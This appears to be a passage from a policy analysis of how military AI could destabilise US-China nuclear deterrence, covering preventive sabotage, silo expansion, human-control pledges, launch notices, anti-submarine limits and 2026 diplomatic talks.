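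No one can say exactly when an AI project becomes a threat to a second strike, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. If Chinese intelligence reported that an American company was about to build a system that could find all of China's missile trucks, satellites could show the data centre but not what the model inside it could do. If China sabotaged the computers, American officials would have to work out who was responsible and whether the intruders had also entered military networks. The United States might retaliate, and China might then fear for its own command system.

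Chinese leaders could stop at several points. They could doubt the report, protest, or move and disguise the trucks. They might also reason that sabotage would only delay the work, because the company would probably have copies of its model elsewhere. The strongest reason for restraint would be confidence that enough missiles would survive whatever the AI could do.

Goldstein and Salib describe the opposite danger, that the first country to develop extremely capable AI might attack its rivals before they catch up. They think nuclear deterrence may well prevent this, because weapons hidden at sea and kept off computer networks could be hard for even such an AI to disable. Both kinds of preventive attack become more likely if leaders overestimate how easily AI could disarm a country.

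### Whether a larger Chinese force would calm a crisis

If Chinese leaders were sure that dozens of their missiles would survive an attack, they could wait for proof that a warning was real. They would have less need to send trucks out of their garrisons early, and the United States would have less reason to consider striking first. Chen and Zhu likewise suggested that a country could offset some of the instability from AI by strengthening its silos against attack.

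These benefits depend on how China uses the silos. More silos make a false alarm less dangerous if China plans to retaliate after an attack, but if it keeps them armed and plans to launch on warning, it could launch more missiles by mistake. China might also take greater risks in a conventional war once it felt safe from nuclear attack, and such a war would create most of the dangers described above.

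Nuclear-armed countries can fight without using nuclear weapons, as India and Pakistan did for several days in May 2025, when India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. But a war over Taiwan could last much longer and involve attacks on bases, submarines and satellites that also serve nuclear forces. A larger Chinese force probably reduces the temptation to launch a surprise attack, but it does less to prevent escalation once a war has begun.

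### Human control, launch notices and limits at sea

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it doesn't cover software that classifies alarms as real or false. A leader who approved a launch because of a computer's false report would still be complying with the statement.

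China's commitment has also become less specific. Saalman points out that China's November 2025 arms-control paper calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without naming nuclear ones. A year later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

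Launch notices address a narrower problem, the risk that officers mistake a missile test for an attack. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, and Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009. The United States and China have announced no such arrangement, although China gave some notice of a test over the Pacific in 2024. It carried out another in July 2026. A regular system would help officers recognise a test if the notice reached them, which it failed to do in the Norwegian case. It would not help with a faulty sensor, as in 1983.

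Limits on anti-submarine warfare could reduce the danger of sinking a missile submarine by mistake. Stefanick quotes a proposal by David Logan to limit operations against Chinese missile submarines and the forces that support them, even if that means giving up some conventional advantage. The US Navy could adopt such limits on its own, by keeping out of certain areas or requiring better identification before an attack. But China could then shelter attack submarines in those areas, and it would have trouble verifying that the Americans were staying out.

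Horowitz proposes a less demanding agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the US and Soviet navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. He thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A version for drones would work best in peacetime, since neither side can see how much autonomy the other's machines have.

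### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue the talks, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2026 officials met quietly to discuss, among other things, an American accusation that China had carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT.

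When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported both agreements). Crisis communications matter more than the AI measures for most of the paths to war described here, because an officer could use them to ask about a missing submarine or an unexplained launch.

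*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that Washington was pushing for such visits. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied proposing any, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026). That week, officials from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France also discussed their nuclear policies in New York, but none of the governments has described the results.

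Unofficial talks can go into more detail. On 9 and 10 November NTI, a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, brought former American officials to Beijing to discuss "fail-safe reviews" with Chinese experts. In these reviews, a country searches its own nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A government can do this without revealing its secrets or waiting for a treaty.

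The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen on 19 November has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's head, Daryl Kimball, called it "useful but woefully insufficient" and wrote that Washington was still not negotiating with either Moscow or Beijing over their arsenals.

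Researchers at Perry World House think agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than a traditional treaty. They argue that although AI changes quickly, militaries adopt it slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. Kimball wants the five governments to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That would slow the arms race, but it would leave the United States with about six times as many warheads as China, so Beijing would probably refuse.
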